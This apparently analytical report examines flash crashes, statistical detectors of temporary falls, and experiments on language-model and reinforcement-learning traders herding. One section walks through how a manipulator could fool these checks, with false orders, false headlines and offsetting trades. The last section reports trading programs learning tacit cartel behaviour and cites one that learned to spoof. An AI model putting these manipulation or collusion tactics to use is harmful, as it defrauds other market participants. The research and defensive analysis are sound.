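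Forced trading probably made the daily moves larger. Many Koreans owned funds that multiply the daily return of a single share, and critics blamed these funds for some of the volatility, according to Lee's "Black Tuesday" report. A fund with $100 million that aims to return twice the daily move of SK hynix holds $200 million of exposure. If the share falls by 12%, the fund loses $24 million and has $76 million left. It then needs only $152 million of exposure but still has $176 million, so it has to sell $24 million, whatever its managers think of the company. After a 12% rise it would have to buy $24 million. Such funds can make both crashes and rebounds steeper, but they don't explain why the index was so much lower five months later.

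### China's argument over quantitative funds

Chinese technology shares also fell in July, with sharp rebounds. On 9 July, the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, rose by 8.41%. On 13 July, 187 shares fell by the maximum that Chinese rules allow in one day. Many people blamed quantitative funds, which use mathematical models to choose and place trades.

According to estimates in the 虎嗅网 article, these funds held 2–3% of the value of tradable shares but did 30–40% of daily trading, and more than half of the trading in some small companies' shares. Critics argue that the funds use similar models and therefore sell at the same time. One academic criticism is that some shares kept falling simply because they were easy to trade, even though the companies' business hadn't deteriorated.

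The funds replied that panic doesn't affect their models, which often buy when prices have fallen too far. Their constant trading also gives other investors someone to trade with. The article suggests that automated buying contributed to the rebounds, but this is a guess based on how prices moved.

Neither the 2–3% nor the 30–40% shows who drove prices down. Heavy trading can involve very little net selling, as it did in May 2010. The funds' small holdings limit how much they could sell in total without borrowing shares, but selling even 2% of a market within a few days could move prices a lot if there were few buyers.

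The defence's figures also have weaknesses. Accounts reserved for institutions appeared more than 900 times on the exchanges' lists of unusual trading between 13 and 17 July, more than the combined total for several brokers' accounts that the market associates with quantitative funds. But a count of appearances doesn't measure how much anyone sold. The article also cites a net outflow of 10.3 billion yuan from electronics shares on 7 July and argues that sales this large and concentrated look like big institutions rearranging their portfolios, but it doesn't identify the sellers.

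The falls in other countries are better evidence. By 21 July, after the same news about Meta and memory profits, the KOSPI was 26% below its high and the main US index of chip shares was nearly 16% below its own. Chinese funds are unlikely to have caused those falls, so they probably didn't start the one in China either.

It is less certain whether automated traders sped up the fall, but they plausibly could have. A fund's model might signal a purchase after a 10% drop while its separate loss limit requires a sale. If many funds set similar limits, they switch from buying to selling together, and a decline that might have taken weeks happens in days. This explanation rests on the logic of the rules, without data on individual funds. The exchanges could test it, because Chinese rules have required automated traders to report to them since July 2025.

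### What a trader could have known on the first day

The table sets out the main evidence available on each day, or within hours of the close.

| Evidence | 5 August 2024 | 23 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News about value | Weak US jobs report, higher Japanese interest rates | Fall in US technology shares, worries about the cost of AI |
| Depth of trading | Very wide option quotes before the US opening | KOSPI closed below the level that set off the halt |
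| Forced sellers | Yen borrowers, larger deposits on index bets | Possibly funds that multiply daily returns |
| Linked markets | Large moves in shares, currencies and crypto | Oil, US bond yields and the dollar little changed |

News would not have helped a program tell the two falls apart. If anything, August 2024 had the clearer bad news. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) did mention concern about AI costs on the day of the Korean fall, but the same kind of worry had just proved a poor guide. Jun's *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026) reported that the KOSPI lost 8.29% on 8 June on fears that the boom in chip earnings was ending. The index regained about nine-tenths of that loss the next day and went on to set its record. A program that learned from this rebound would have bought during the fall on 23 June.

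Linked markets would have been a misleading guide to which fall would last. On 23 June oil, US government bond yields and the dollar barely changed, so a Korean analyst attributed the fall to investors taking profits in chip shares. In August 2024 nearly everything had moved. A rule that treats a fall as lasting only if related assets also move would have classed August's fall as lasting and June's as temporary. Over any horizon longer than a few weeks, both classifications were wrong. The rule failed in June because doubts about one industry's profits in 2028 need not affect the price of oil. Shares in other memory-chip makers were a better comparison, but Micron's results two days later pointed to a recovery.

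Prices after a halt were no more reliable as a guide to whether a fall would last. In May 2010, buyers returned after a five-second pause, which was a good sign that the fall was temporary. On 23 June 2026, the KOSPI closed below the level that had triggered the halt, which suggested a lasting fall, but most of it reversed within two days. On 26 June, the index was down 8.18% during the halt and recovered to finish 5.81% down, which looked more hopeful, but by 14 July it had lost another 18%.

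Evidence of forced selling would have been the most useful. In August 2024 the yen and the Swiss franc, which investors often borrow, rose sharply, while the Mexican peso, which they often invest in, fell. This pattern fits the unwinding of carry trades, although the yen and the franc also tend to rise when investors are frightened. Once borrowers have finished selling, there is less reason for prices to stay low. On 23 June 2026, Korea's leveraged funds would also have supported a forecast of a rebound, which would have been correct over two days. Checks made that day could not have accounted for Meta's announcement nine days later.

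The fall of 23 June therefore has no single correct label. Measured over two days, it was mostly temporary. The longer decline from June to December was a genuine correction, because investors lowered their forecasts of chip profits and prices stayed down. Calling the first day part of that correction assumes that sellers were already acting on the doubts that became widespread in July. Some probably were, but investors put most of those doubts aside when Micron reported its results.

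If the KOSPI climbs back above 9,000 in 2027 because demand for memory chips is stronger than investors now expect, the 2026 decline still won't have been a flash crash, because investors will have revised their estimate of value twice, first down and then up. South Korea also had a regime change in volatility, whatever happens to prices later. According to Park, the exchange had triggered its five-minute curb on program trading 62 times in 2026 by 25 November, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis.

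## Statistical tests for temporary price falls

During the Korean fall of June 2026, traders had to use judgement to weigh the news, linked markets and signs of forced selling. Statistical tests replace parts of that judgement with calculations. Some measure how steadily a price is falling, some measure how one-sided the trading is, and others check whether volatility has changed. None can measure what an asset is worth, so a test can correctly flag a fall as abnormal without showing whether it will last.

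### The drift burst test

Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, started from a standard model of how a price moves:

d*X* = *μ* d*t* + *σ* d*W* + d*J*.

*X* is the logarithm of the price, so a small change in *X* is roughly the percentage change in the price. The drift *μ* moves the price steadily in one direction, the volatility *σ* sets the size of the random moves *W*, and *J* adds sudden jumps.

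Drift is normally negligible over short periods, because it grows in proportion to time while random moves grow with the square root of time. An index that gains 8% a year with a volatility of 16% drifts by less than 0.0001% in a minute of trading, but its typical random move in that minute is about 0.05%. A drift burst is a short period in which a price moves so steadily in one direction that ordinary volatility can't explain it.

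The test estimates the drift and the volatility from recent prices and compares them:

*T* = √(*h* / *K*₂) × (estimated drift / estimated volatility).

Here *h* is the length of the window, and *K*₂ is a constant that depends on how much weight the test gives to recent prices. If every price change *r* in the window has equal weight, the formula reduces to Σ*r* / √(Σ*r*²). The table applies this simple version to three falls of 0.5%, each made up of 25 price changes.

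| Type of fall | Price changes | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 25 falls of 0.02% | −5.0 |
| Jump | One fall of 0.50%, then 24 changes of zero | −1.0 |
| Volatile market | 15 falls and 10 rises, all of 0.10% | −1.0 |

Only the steady fall gives a large *T*. A single jump raises the estimated volatility as much as the estimated drift, and in a volatile market the rises cancel many of the falls. The researchers' version gives recent prices more weight, so a single jump gives a *T* of about 1.4 in either direction, which is still small.

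They calculated *T* every five seconds, using five minutes of prices for the drift and 25 minutes for the volatility. That gives up to about 10,000 readings a day, and the usual cut-off of about 2 would flag some 500 of them by chance. They therefore used cut-offs between 4 and 6. Small crashes are still hard to find. In one set of simulations with a strict cut-off and moderately raised volatility, the test detected 94% of crashes of nearly 1.5% but only 22% of those of about 0.5%.

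### How often drift bursts reverse

Christensen and colleagues applied the test to six heavily traded futures from January 2012 to December 2017, starting two years earlier for the E-mini to include the flash crash of May 2010. The table shows their results for both sudden rises and falls, using a cut-off of 4.5. The last column is the average relationship between the size of a burst and the price move over the next five minutes.

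| Future | Bursts | Followed by a move the other way | Rebound for each 1% of the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 615 | 66% | 0.23% |
| Crude oil | 667 | 70% | 0.23% |
| E-mini | 202 | 71% | 0.36% |
| Gold | 542 | 78% | 0.17% |
| Corn | 29 | 86% | 0.16% |
| US ten-year Treasury note | 46 | 72% | 0.29% |
| All six | 2,101 | 71% | 0.23% |

This is about one burst a week for each contract. After 71% of them, the price reversed at least slightly over the next five minutes. The typical rebound was less than a quarter of the burst, so the researchers overstate the similarity when they say these events resemble flash crashes. Some prices may have recovered fully later.

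In the other 29% of cases, the price did not turn back within five minutes. Detecting a drift burst therefore doesn't show that a fall is temporary. When real news takes a few minutes to spread, the price can slide steadily to its new level, and the slide produces the same large *T* as a flash crash.

Trading volume helps a little in identifying temporary falls. The researchers compared 253 sharp falls in the E-mini, using a cut-off of 4 and at most one event a day. Falls with volume above the average for these events averaged 0.55%, and the price regained 0.13% in the next five minutes. Falls with lower volume averaged 0.27% and regained 0.05%. In the steepest quarter of falls, the average rebound was 0.43% when volume was high and 0.14% when it was low. Sudden rises showed no such pattern.

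In a 1988 model by Grossman and Miller, market makers who buy from an urgent seller demand a discount, which becomes their profit when the price recovers. The discount grows with the size of the sale and shrinks as more market makers compete, in proportion to 1 / (1 + *M*), where *M* is their number. If five of nine market makers leave, the discount doubles. A large sale into a market with few market makers should therefore produce a steep fall and a strong rebound.

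The volume result depends partly on a few extreme days. When Christensen and colleagues removed the strongest tenth of E-mini bursts, the rebound for each 1% of the burst shrank from 0.26% to 0.14%, although the share of bursts that reversed barely changed. Heavy volume can also come from investors selling on genuine bad news, so after a steep fall it is more useful for predicting a larger rebound than for testing whether the price will rebound at all.

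### Waiting for the rebound

Flora and Renò (2022), in *V-shapes*, extended the test to look for a steep fall followed by a steep recovery. They calculate

*V* = √*h* × *T*₋ × *T*₊.

*T*₋ is the drift burst statistic for prices just before a chosen moment, and *T*₊ is the same statistic for prices just after it. In practice the unit of time is chosen so that √*h* equals one, and *V* is then the product of *T*₋ and *T*₊. Suppose *T*₋ is −5. If the price then climbs steadily and *T*₊ is 4, *V* is −20, which signals a V-shape. If the price stays low and *T*₊ is 0.2, *V* is only −1. If the price keeps falling and *T*₊ is −4, *V* is +20.

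The test can detect a temporary fall only after prices have begun to rebound. With a five-minute window, the full calculation needs prices from the five minutes after the low. A regulator investigating a crash the next day can use the test, but a trader deciding whether to sell at the low can't.

Flora and Renò checked the test against 14 miniature flash crashes that the SEC cited when it fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for poor controls on erroneous orders. The test detected 12, and the two it missed each consisted of only one or two trades. On 6 May 2010 *V* reached −24.6, a value that volatility alone would produce in about 0.006% of cases.

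The test found no significant V-shape in the US market's fall and recovery during the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020. The researchers concluded that prices were absorbing news efficiently, but the result is weak evidence for this because very high volatility makes a real V-shape harder to detect.

A significant *V* doesn't show that most of a fall was temporary. In one simulation, the price dropped from 100 to 96 and recovered only to 98, because the asset's value had fallen by 2%. The test still detected a V-shape in 79% of runs at the 1% significance level. Finding out how much of the fall reversed requires a separate measurement.

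The published version, also called *V-shapes* (2025), reports that flash crashes are more likely after periods of high volume, low volatility, increased algorithmic activity and large price moves per trade. A firm could use these conditions to decide when to be more careful, but not to identify which later fall will reverse.

### VPIN and the dispute over May 2010

VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, measures how one-sided recent trading has been. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time, so it updates faster in a busy market. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, give the formula as

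VPIN = Σ |*V*ₛ − *V*ᵦ| / (*nV*).

*V*ₛ and *V*ᵦ are the volumes of selling and buying in a bucket, *V* is the total volume of a bucket, and *n* is the number of buckets. Suppose there are three buckets of 1,000 contracts each.

| Bucket | Buying | Selling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 800 |

VPIN is 1,400 / 3,000, or 0.47. The next bucket replaces the first, and if buying and selling are equal in it, VPIN drops to 0.40. The usual version has 50 buckets, each holding a fiftieth of an average day's volume.

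Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buying" here means trades in which the buyer was in more of a hurry than the seller. Easley and colleagues estimate the volume of these trades from price changes. If the price doesn't change over a minute, they count half the minute's volume as buying. If it falls by one standard deviation, they count 16% as buying and 84% as selling.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who invented VPIN, claimed that it had given a clear warning of the 2010 flash crash. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010), they proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN to help market makers manage such risks. They reported that VPIN had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 pm, two minutes before the mutual fund began selling. In their 2012 paper, they said it had been extreme for at least two hours before the crash. They also disclosed that they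 had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN and found that it reached its record high only after the crash. Its level just before the crash was high, but VPIN had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. A newer version of VPIN had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

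They also found that VPIN rises with trading volume even if the balance between buyers and sellers stays the same. The original version counted all trades in a minute as buying or all as selling, depending on the price change. Suppose a bucket holds 40,000 contracts and each minute is equally likely to count as buying or selling. If 4,000 contracts trade per minute, the bucket covers ten minutes whose imbalances partly cancel, and the average imbalance is about 25%. If 40,000 trade per minute, the bucket covers one minute, so the imbalance is always 100%.

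In their reply, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, said that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked a method they didn't advocate and conclusions they hadn't drawn. They said that independent research supported VPIN. They also argued that isolated higher readings on earlier days were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. (A reading at the 99% level is higher than 99% of all readings.)

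Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, replied that their study had covered both versions of VPIN. An hour before the price collapsed, the original version was at its 95.3% level and the newer one at its 78.7% level. The newer version, which produces about 50 readings a day, reached even its 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight times a year.

The critics have the better case about May 2010, since they counted the earlier days when VPIN was equally high, and the reply didn't explain why those days had no crash. VPIN does tend to be high before volatile periods, but the newer version estimates buying and selling from price changes, so it partly measures volatility that has already begun and tends to continue. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN didn't improve volatility forecasts that already accounted for current volume and volatility.

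Even a reliable VPIN would be a poor guide to whether a fall will last, because one-sided trading can come from a fund that needs cash as well as from investors with bad news. VPIN was also high on 14 March 2011, before US index futures lost about 2.5% as the Fukushima nuclear crisis worsened.

### Detecting a regime change

A change-point detector looks for the moment when a market's usual behaviour changes. One common method, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of unusually high readings:

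*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *x* − *k*).

Here *x* is the latest reading, such as the size of the day's price move, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *C* passes a limit.

Suppose an index normally moves 1% a day, and a regime change raises that to 2%. With *k* at 1.5 and a limit of 3, *C* rises by 0.5 a day and passes the limit on the seventh day. A single 5% move would set off the alarm at once, even if the market were calm again the next day. Raising the limit to 6 would prevent that false alarm, but detecting the real change would take 13 days.

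Hidden-state models face the same problem. In these models, the market is always in one of several states, such as calm or stressed, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a calm market has a 1% chance each day of becoming stressed and, for simplicity, then stays stressed. If each day's price move is four times as likely in a stressed market as in a calm one, the model's probability of stress is 4% after one day, 17% after two, 46% after three and 78% after four. A much larger move would raise this probability faster, but one large move can't show that the new behaviour will persist.

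Flora and Renò used a hidden-state model to study a crash in Italian government bonds in May 2018. They found a brief period of distress, followed by a longer one in which volatility was about twice its earlier level. To estimate when these changes occurred, they could use later prices that a trader on the day of the crash didn't have.

CUSUM methods work better for short bursts, because they only need to detect that something unusual is happening. *Real-Time Detection of Local No-Arbitrage Violations* (Andersen, Todorov and Zhou, 2023) found just over 1,000 abnormal episodes in 3,500 days of S&P 500 futures, and usually detected them within a few minutes. But more than half the episodes lasted less than ten minutes, so much of the move could be over before the alarm. The paper accepted a false-alarm rate of about 6% a day, which would mean roughly 210 false alarms in that period. The method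 also uses option prices to measure volatility, which can be unreliable in a panic, as they were in August 2024.

### What newer detectors achieve

In *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tried to detect trouble before prices become volatile. Their detector combines a hidden-state model with direct measures of the order book, including one that tracks steady declines in the number of waiting orders. It raises an alarm when the strongest of these signals rises sharply.

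In 200 simulated runs, the detector gave an average of 18.6 time steps' warning and raised no false alarms, but it missed 46% of the stressed periods. The absence of false alarms means little, because the simulated market never recovered from a gradual decline in liquidity without first becoming stressed. In a real market, orders often thin out and then return, and the detector might raise a false alarm each time.

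The method was also tested on a week of bitcoin order-book data with five stressed periods. It detected four of them, an average of 38 seconds early, while older methods reacted late. This is encouraging, but four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from about 30% to 99%.

*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that made a large profit in the crypto crash of 10 October 2025 by betting on a fall and holding the position for about 20 seconds. The model relied mainly on order-book imbalance. This result comes from a single crash, and predicting the next 20 seconds is much easier than predicting whether a price will recover by the end of the day. Neither study tested whether its model could tell temporary falls from lasting ones.

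### Checking linked markets

A cross-market check, such as comparing the E-mini with SPY in May 2010, tests whether other prices have moved as they should if the bad news were real. It can make a temporary fall look genuine or a lasting one look temporary. The false AP tweet of 2013 caused only a very brief fall, but it moved five of the six futures that Christensen and colleagues studied, all except corn. In June 2026, linked markets stayed calm on the first day of a decline that lasted for months.

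Such a check should therefore change a probability instead of settling the question. Suppose a program starts with a 60% probability that a sharp fall is temporary. Past data could help set this figure. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) collected 66 bitcoin falls, of which 43, or 65%, fully reversed by its definition. This percentage isn't a clean base rate, because the researchers deliberately kept the other 23 falls for comparison. Falls in other markets might also behave differently.

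Suppose also that linked markets stay calm in 70% of temporary falls but only 10% of lasting ones. If they are calm this time, the probability that the fall is temporary becomes

(0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.42 / 0.46 ≈ 91%.

If the linked markets have moved too, it drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or 33%.

The program could then add another check, such as whether new bids are quickly replacing those that sellers have used up. If this happens twice as often in temporary falls as in lasting ones, seeing it raises the probability that the fall is temporary from 91% to about 95%. But if the bidders returned only because linked markets were calm, the probability should stay at 91%.

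### Deciding whether to sell

A high probability is not enough to justify holding, because the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. Suppose a share has fallen from 100 to 95. If the fall is temporary, the price will return to 99, so selling now gives up 4 a share. If it is lasting, the price will sink to 85, so holding loses 10. If *p* is the probability that the fall is temporary, holding is better on average when

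4*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10 / 14 ≈ 71%.

| What the program knows | Probability that the fall is temporary | Expected gain from holding instead of selling |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 60% | −1.60 |
| Linked markets are calm | 91% | +2.78 |
| Linked markets have moved | 33% | −5.33 |

A program without the check should sell, even though the fall is more likely to be temporary than not. With the check, it should hold when linked markets are calm and sell when they aren't. The program then earns 1.28 a share more on average than if it always sold, because linked markets are calm in 46% of falls, and in those falls holding earns an average of 2.78 a share more than selling.

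The benefit shrinks if the check takes time. Suppose it takes a minute, and in that minute the price drops by another 2 in lasting falls but doesn't change in temporary ones. The program then sells at the lower price in the 36% of cases where the fall is lasting and linked markets have moved. That costs 0.72 on average and leaves a benefit of 0.56. If the price dropped by 4 in that minute, the delay would cost more than the check saved.

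Borrowing can also raise the probability needed to justify holding. Suppose a lasting fall would trigger a forced sale that costs one trader the equivalent of 50 a share. This trader should hold only if the probability that the fall is temporary is above 50 / 54, or about 93%. At 91%, the trader should sell, though one who hasn't borrowed could sensibly hold on the same evidence.

### How a manipulator could defeat the checks

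A manipulator who wants the program to sell cheaply can push down both the share and a linked market. Suppose the manipulator has pushed the share to $95, and the program will sell 200,000 shares if a linked future also falls by 1%. Selling $100 million of the future at an average of 0.5% below its starting price might be enough to cause that fall. If the manipulator later buys the futures back at the starting price, they lose $500,000. Buying the program's shares at $95 and reselling them at $99 earns $800,000, leaving $300,000 to cover the cost of pushing down the share.

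The program could instead require two of three equally deep linked markets to fall before it sells. The manipulator would then have to spend $1 million on futures to earn $800,000. But the program would hold for too long when real bad news affected only one of the three.

A seller who knows of real bad news has the opposite aim, to make the fall look temporary, and can buy in linked markets to keep them calm. This costs more the longer it lasts, because the seller accumulates assets that may lose value once the news is public. If such buying became common enough to keep linked markets calm in 42% of lasting falls instead of 10%, the probability that a fall is temporary when linked markets are calm would be only 71%. That is the program's threshold for holding, so the check would no longer be useful.

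A manipulator can hide a fall from the drift burst test by adding price moves that cancel out, because they raise the estimated volatility. In the earlier example, 25 falls of 0.02% gave a *T* of −5. Adding a 0.1% drop and then a 0.1% rise leaves the total fall unchanged but shrinks *T* to −2.9, so the test would miss the burst at a cut-off of 4. Christensen and colleagues average neighbouring prices, which would remove some of the effect if the two added moves came close together. Moving the price both ways is cheap in a thinly traded token but expensive in the E-mini.

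If a check relies on quotes, a manipulator can distort it with false orders, which can cost much less than real trades. In the October 2025 crash, one large buy order made the model in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* sharply raise its price forecast and trade at once. The paper doesn't say that the order was false, but it warns that a single such false order could set off a cascade of automated trades. A check based only on completed trades would be harder to manipulate this way, but it would react later to a genuine change in the order book.

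A false headline can be cheaper still, because other traders then pay to move the linked markets, as they did after the AP tweet.

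## Experiments on whether AI traders move together

A false headline that fools one small trading program does little harm to anyone else. But if thousands of programs use the same language model, they may all sell in response, which could cause a flash crash that none of them could cause alone. Economists call it herding when traders act alike, either because they copy one another or because they react the same way to the same signal.

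Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about the risks of AI trading since 2024, when his *Monsters in the deep?* considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall was concerned about "deep trading agents", which trade with little supervision and which human traders may not fully understand. He thought they might amplify outside shocks or collude without being detected.

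In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, but named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In the speech "Principals and Agents" on 11 November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (summarised in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

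The economist Tobias Adrian, who has led the International Monetary Fund's work on financial markets, separated two questions in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026). The first is whether the high share prices of AI companies are a risk to the financial system, and the second is how AI is changing the way finance works. The Korean decline of 2026 concerns the first question. Investors lowered their forecasts of chip profits, which they could have done in a market with no AI traders.

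Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put the worry about AI traders into a formula:

*r* = *φρβ* / *λ*′.

Here *r* measures the risk to the whole market, *φ* is the share of the market that uses AI, and *ρ* is the correlation between the signals of different algorithms. *β* is how strongly the algorithms' predictions feed back into the prices they predict, and *λ*′ is the price impact of trades. If the other terms stay the same, a market with 40% adoption and a correlation of 0.25 is as risky as one with 10% adoption and a correlation of 1. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large the correlation is in real markets.

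### Copying others and reacting alike

A trader copies others when it follows their trades even though its own information favors the opposite trade. Traders who all sell after reading the same bad news are not copying anyone, though the effect on the price may be identical. Hiding recent trades from a program might stop it from copying, but would not stop programs from reacting the same way to a headline they all read.

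Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 million of a share, and a certain kind of headline leads each fund to sell everything with a probability of 10%. They sell $10 million on average, but the risk to the market depends on how far a bad day can exceed that average. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two funds' decisions, the standard deviation of total sales, in millions of dollars, is

√[100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99*ρ*)].

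| Correlation between two funds' decisions | Standard deviation of total sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 million |
| 0.05 | $7.3 million |
| 0.2 | $13.7 million |
| 1 | $30.0 million |

With a correlation of 1, all 100 funds sell one time in ten, and otherwise none do. A correlation of just 0.05 would be hard to notice by watching any two funds, but it more than doubles the typical variation in how many sell.

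Having more traders doesn't solve the problem. If 10,000 smaller funds shared the same $100 million, the standard deviation would drop to $0.3 million if they decided independently, but it would still be $13.4 million if their decisions had a correlation of 0.2.

### The Federal Reserve experiment

The best-known experiment on copying is by Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve. Their 2025 paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, this time with language models. Hansen and Lee gave the models instructions that mirrored the professionals' and compared the two sets of trades. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

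In this type of game, each trader sees the trading history and receives a private clue about an asset's value that is right more often than not. The difficulty is deciding how much to trust the clue and how much to trust the history.

Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability, and each trader gets a clue that is right 70% of the time. Two traders have already bought, so both probably had clues pointing to 100. A third trader has a clue pointing to 0. It cancels out one of the earlier clues, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the third trader values it at 70.

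If the price is still 50, the third trader should buy despite the bad clue. So should later traders, and their buying reveals no new information. But if the price has risen to about 84, the correct value after two good clues, the third trader should sell. A price that adjusts fully therefore removes the reason to copy. If the price has risen only to 60, perhaps because the market maker suspects that the buyers knew nothing, copying is profitable again.

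Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the trader's private information. In an information cascade, a trader instead sets that information aside because of what others have done. The ranges in the table show how the results, averaged over the four models, varied across versions of the game.

| Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
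| Decisions in an information cascade | about 20% | 0–9% |

When the models did ignore their own clues, they traded against the market trend. Traders who buy into a fall would cushion a flash crash but would lose money in a genuine correction. The explanations the models gave also showed that they gave too little weight to the trading history, which contains other traders' information, and this sometimes reduced their profit.

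The researchers then added guidance on how to maximise profit, to mimic the tuning that a financial firm would probably do. The professionals had not received this guidance. With it, the models set aside their own clues when that was the most profitable choice. The paper's abstract describes this as inducing the agents to herd, while its introduction adds that they remained reluctant to do so. The low rates of copying therefore depend partly on the instructions, and a firm that trades for profit is likely to include similar guidance.

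Another variation, which used colours as clues, gave a more worrying result. The models did about as well as before when green meant that a high value was likely and red meant that a low value was likely, but they made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the two meanings. Presumably the models had learned from human writing to associate red with losses, and this association overrode the rules they had been given.

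None of that involves copying. A hundred agents with the same misreading would all make the same wrong trade, even if none could see what the others were doing. Hansen and Lee also note that in their results, language models' answers vary less than people's, as another team had found in experiments on price forecasts. A market of such agents could be more uniform than a human one, even with less copying.

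Hansen and Lee say explicitly that their experiment did not examine the danger of many firms using similar models. Each of their traders received a separate clue, whereas agents in a real market often read the same headline. Wang and Saxena's tests of fake headlines come closer to examining that danger. Their three models came from different companies, yet all three usually sold after the same unsourced report. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

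### A market with only AI traders

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, studied markets in which all the agents knew the same facts about the asset and saw the same prices. They used 14 language models. Some markets had 20 agents running on one model, and others had 24 agents split equally between two models.

Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest a round, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. The average dividend was 0.7, so a share was worth

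0.7 / 0.05 = 14,

because 14 units of cash would earn the same 0.7 in interest. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back all the shares at a fixed price, which kept this value from shrinking as the end approached. Unlike real traders, the agents could calculate the share's value from the rules.

In each round the agents wrote down their plans, forecast the price and submitted orders. Shares then traded at the single price at which the most would change hands. The agents didn't know who they were trading with, and they couldn't borrow or sell shares they didn't own.

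Much like human investors, the agents sold shares that had gained value, held on to those that had lost it, and expected recent price moves to continue. But their trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do. When prices climbed far above 14, some agents wrote that they were buying because the price was rising and that they planned to sell to someone else later.

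Agents that forecast from recent prices can move together without intending to copy each other. If one agent's purchase raises the price, the other 19 see the rise, forecast another and buy. They have in effect copied the first agent, but each would have done the same if real news had caused the rise. This experiment therefore can't fully separate copying from reacting alike, and neither can anyone who sees only prices in a real market.

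Ouyang and Sui found that prompts discouraging particular biases in the agents made the bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts encouraging those biases made them larger. They suggest that regulators could use such prompts to stabilise markets.

A prompt that tells every agent to ignore trends and compare the price with the asset's value works well in the laboratory, where the value is known to be 14. This would be harder in a real market, where agents have to estimate the value. Agents with the same model and prompt would probably arrive at similar estimates, and they might all sell when the price passed that level. Still, the result shows that a popular supplier's default prompt could matter as much as the model itself.

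The design also makes bubbles easier than they would be in most real markets. The agents began with 25 units of cash for every share, and interest and dividends had raised that to almost 90 by the last round, so they had plenty of money to support prices far above 14. They could sell shares they held but couldn't bet on a fall in the price. Hansen and Lee cite an earlier study by Henning and colleagues in which language-model traders kept prices close to the asset's value. The choice of models and instructions might explain the difference between the results, which makes it hard to defend a general claim that AI traders cause or prevent bubbles.

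### Trading less without an agreement

Language models learn mostly from text, but reinforcement learning programs, such as the one that learned to spoof in Byrd's simulation, learn from the results of their own trades. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that several of these programs can learn to act like a cartel without communicating or intending to collude.

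According to Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), each program keeps a table with an estimated profit for every combination of market conditions and possible trade. It usually chooses the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, then updates the estimate for the trade it made based on the result. In the simulated market, the programs acted as speculators who get information about an asset's value before others do. They traded with a market maker, random traders and long-term investors who ignore the news.

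To see what speculators gain from selling less, suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is worth only $90. The price falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares they sell between them, and both sell at the resulting price. They buy the shares back at $90 once the news is public.

| Behaviour | Shares each sells | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | $93.33 | $11,111 |
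| Both hold back | 2,500 | $95.00 | $12,500 |
| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | $93.75 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

A speculator who stops holding back while the other continues earns an extra $1,563 once. If the other responds by competing hard from then on, both earn $1,389 less per round than they would by holding back, so after two rounds the first speculator is worse off overall. The programs in the Wharton simulations learned a strategy of this kind. They traded cautiously while the price stayed within a certain range and aggressively when it moved outside that range.

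This works only if the programs can tell from the price who has stopped colluding. They could when random traders moved the price very little. With more noise, anyone could have caused a low price, and at a middling level of noise the collusion disappeared. It returned at high levels for a different reason, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs wrongly stopped trying them.

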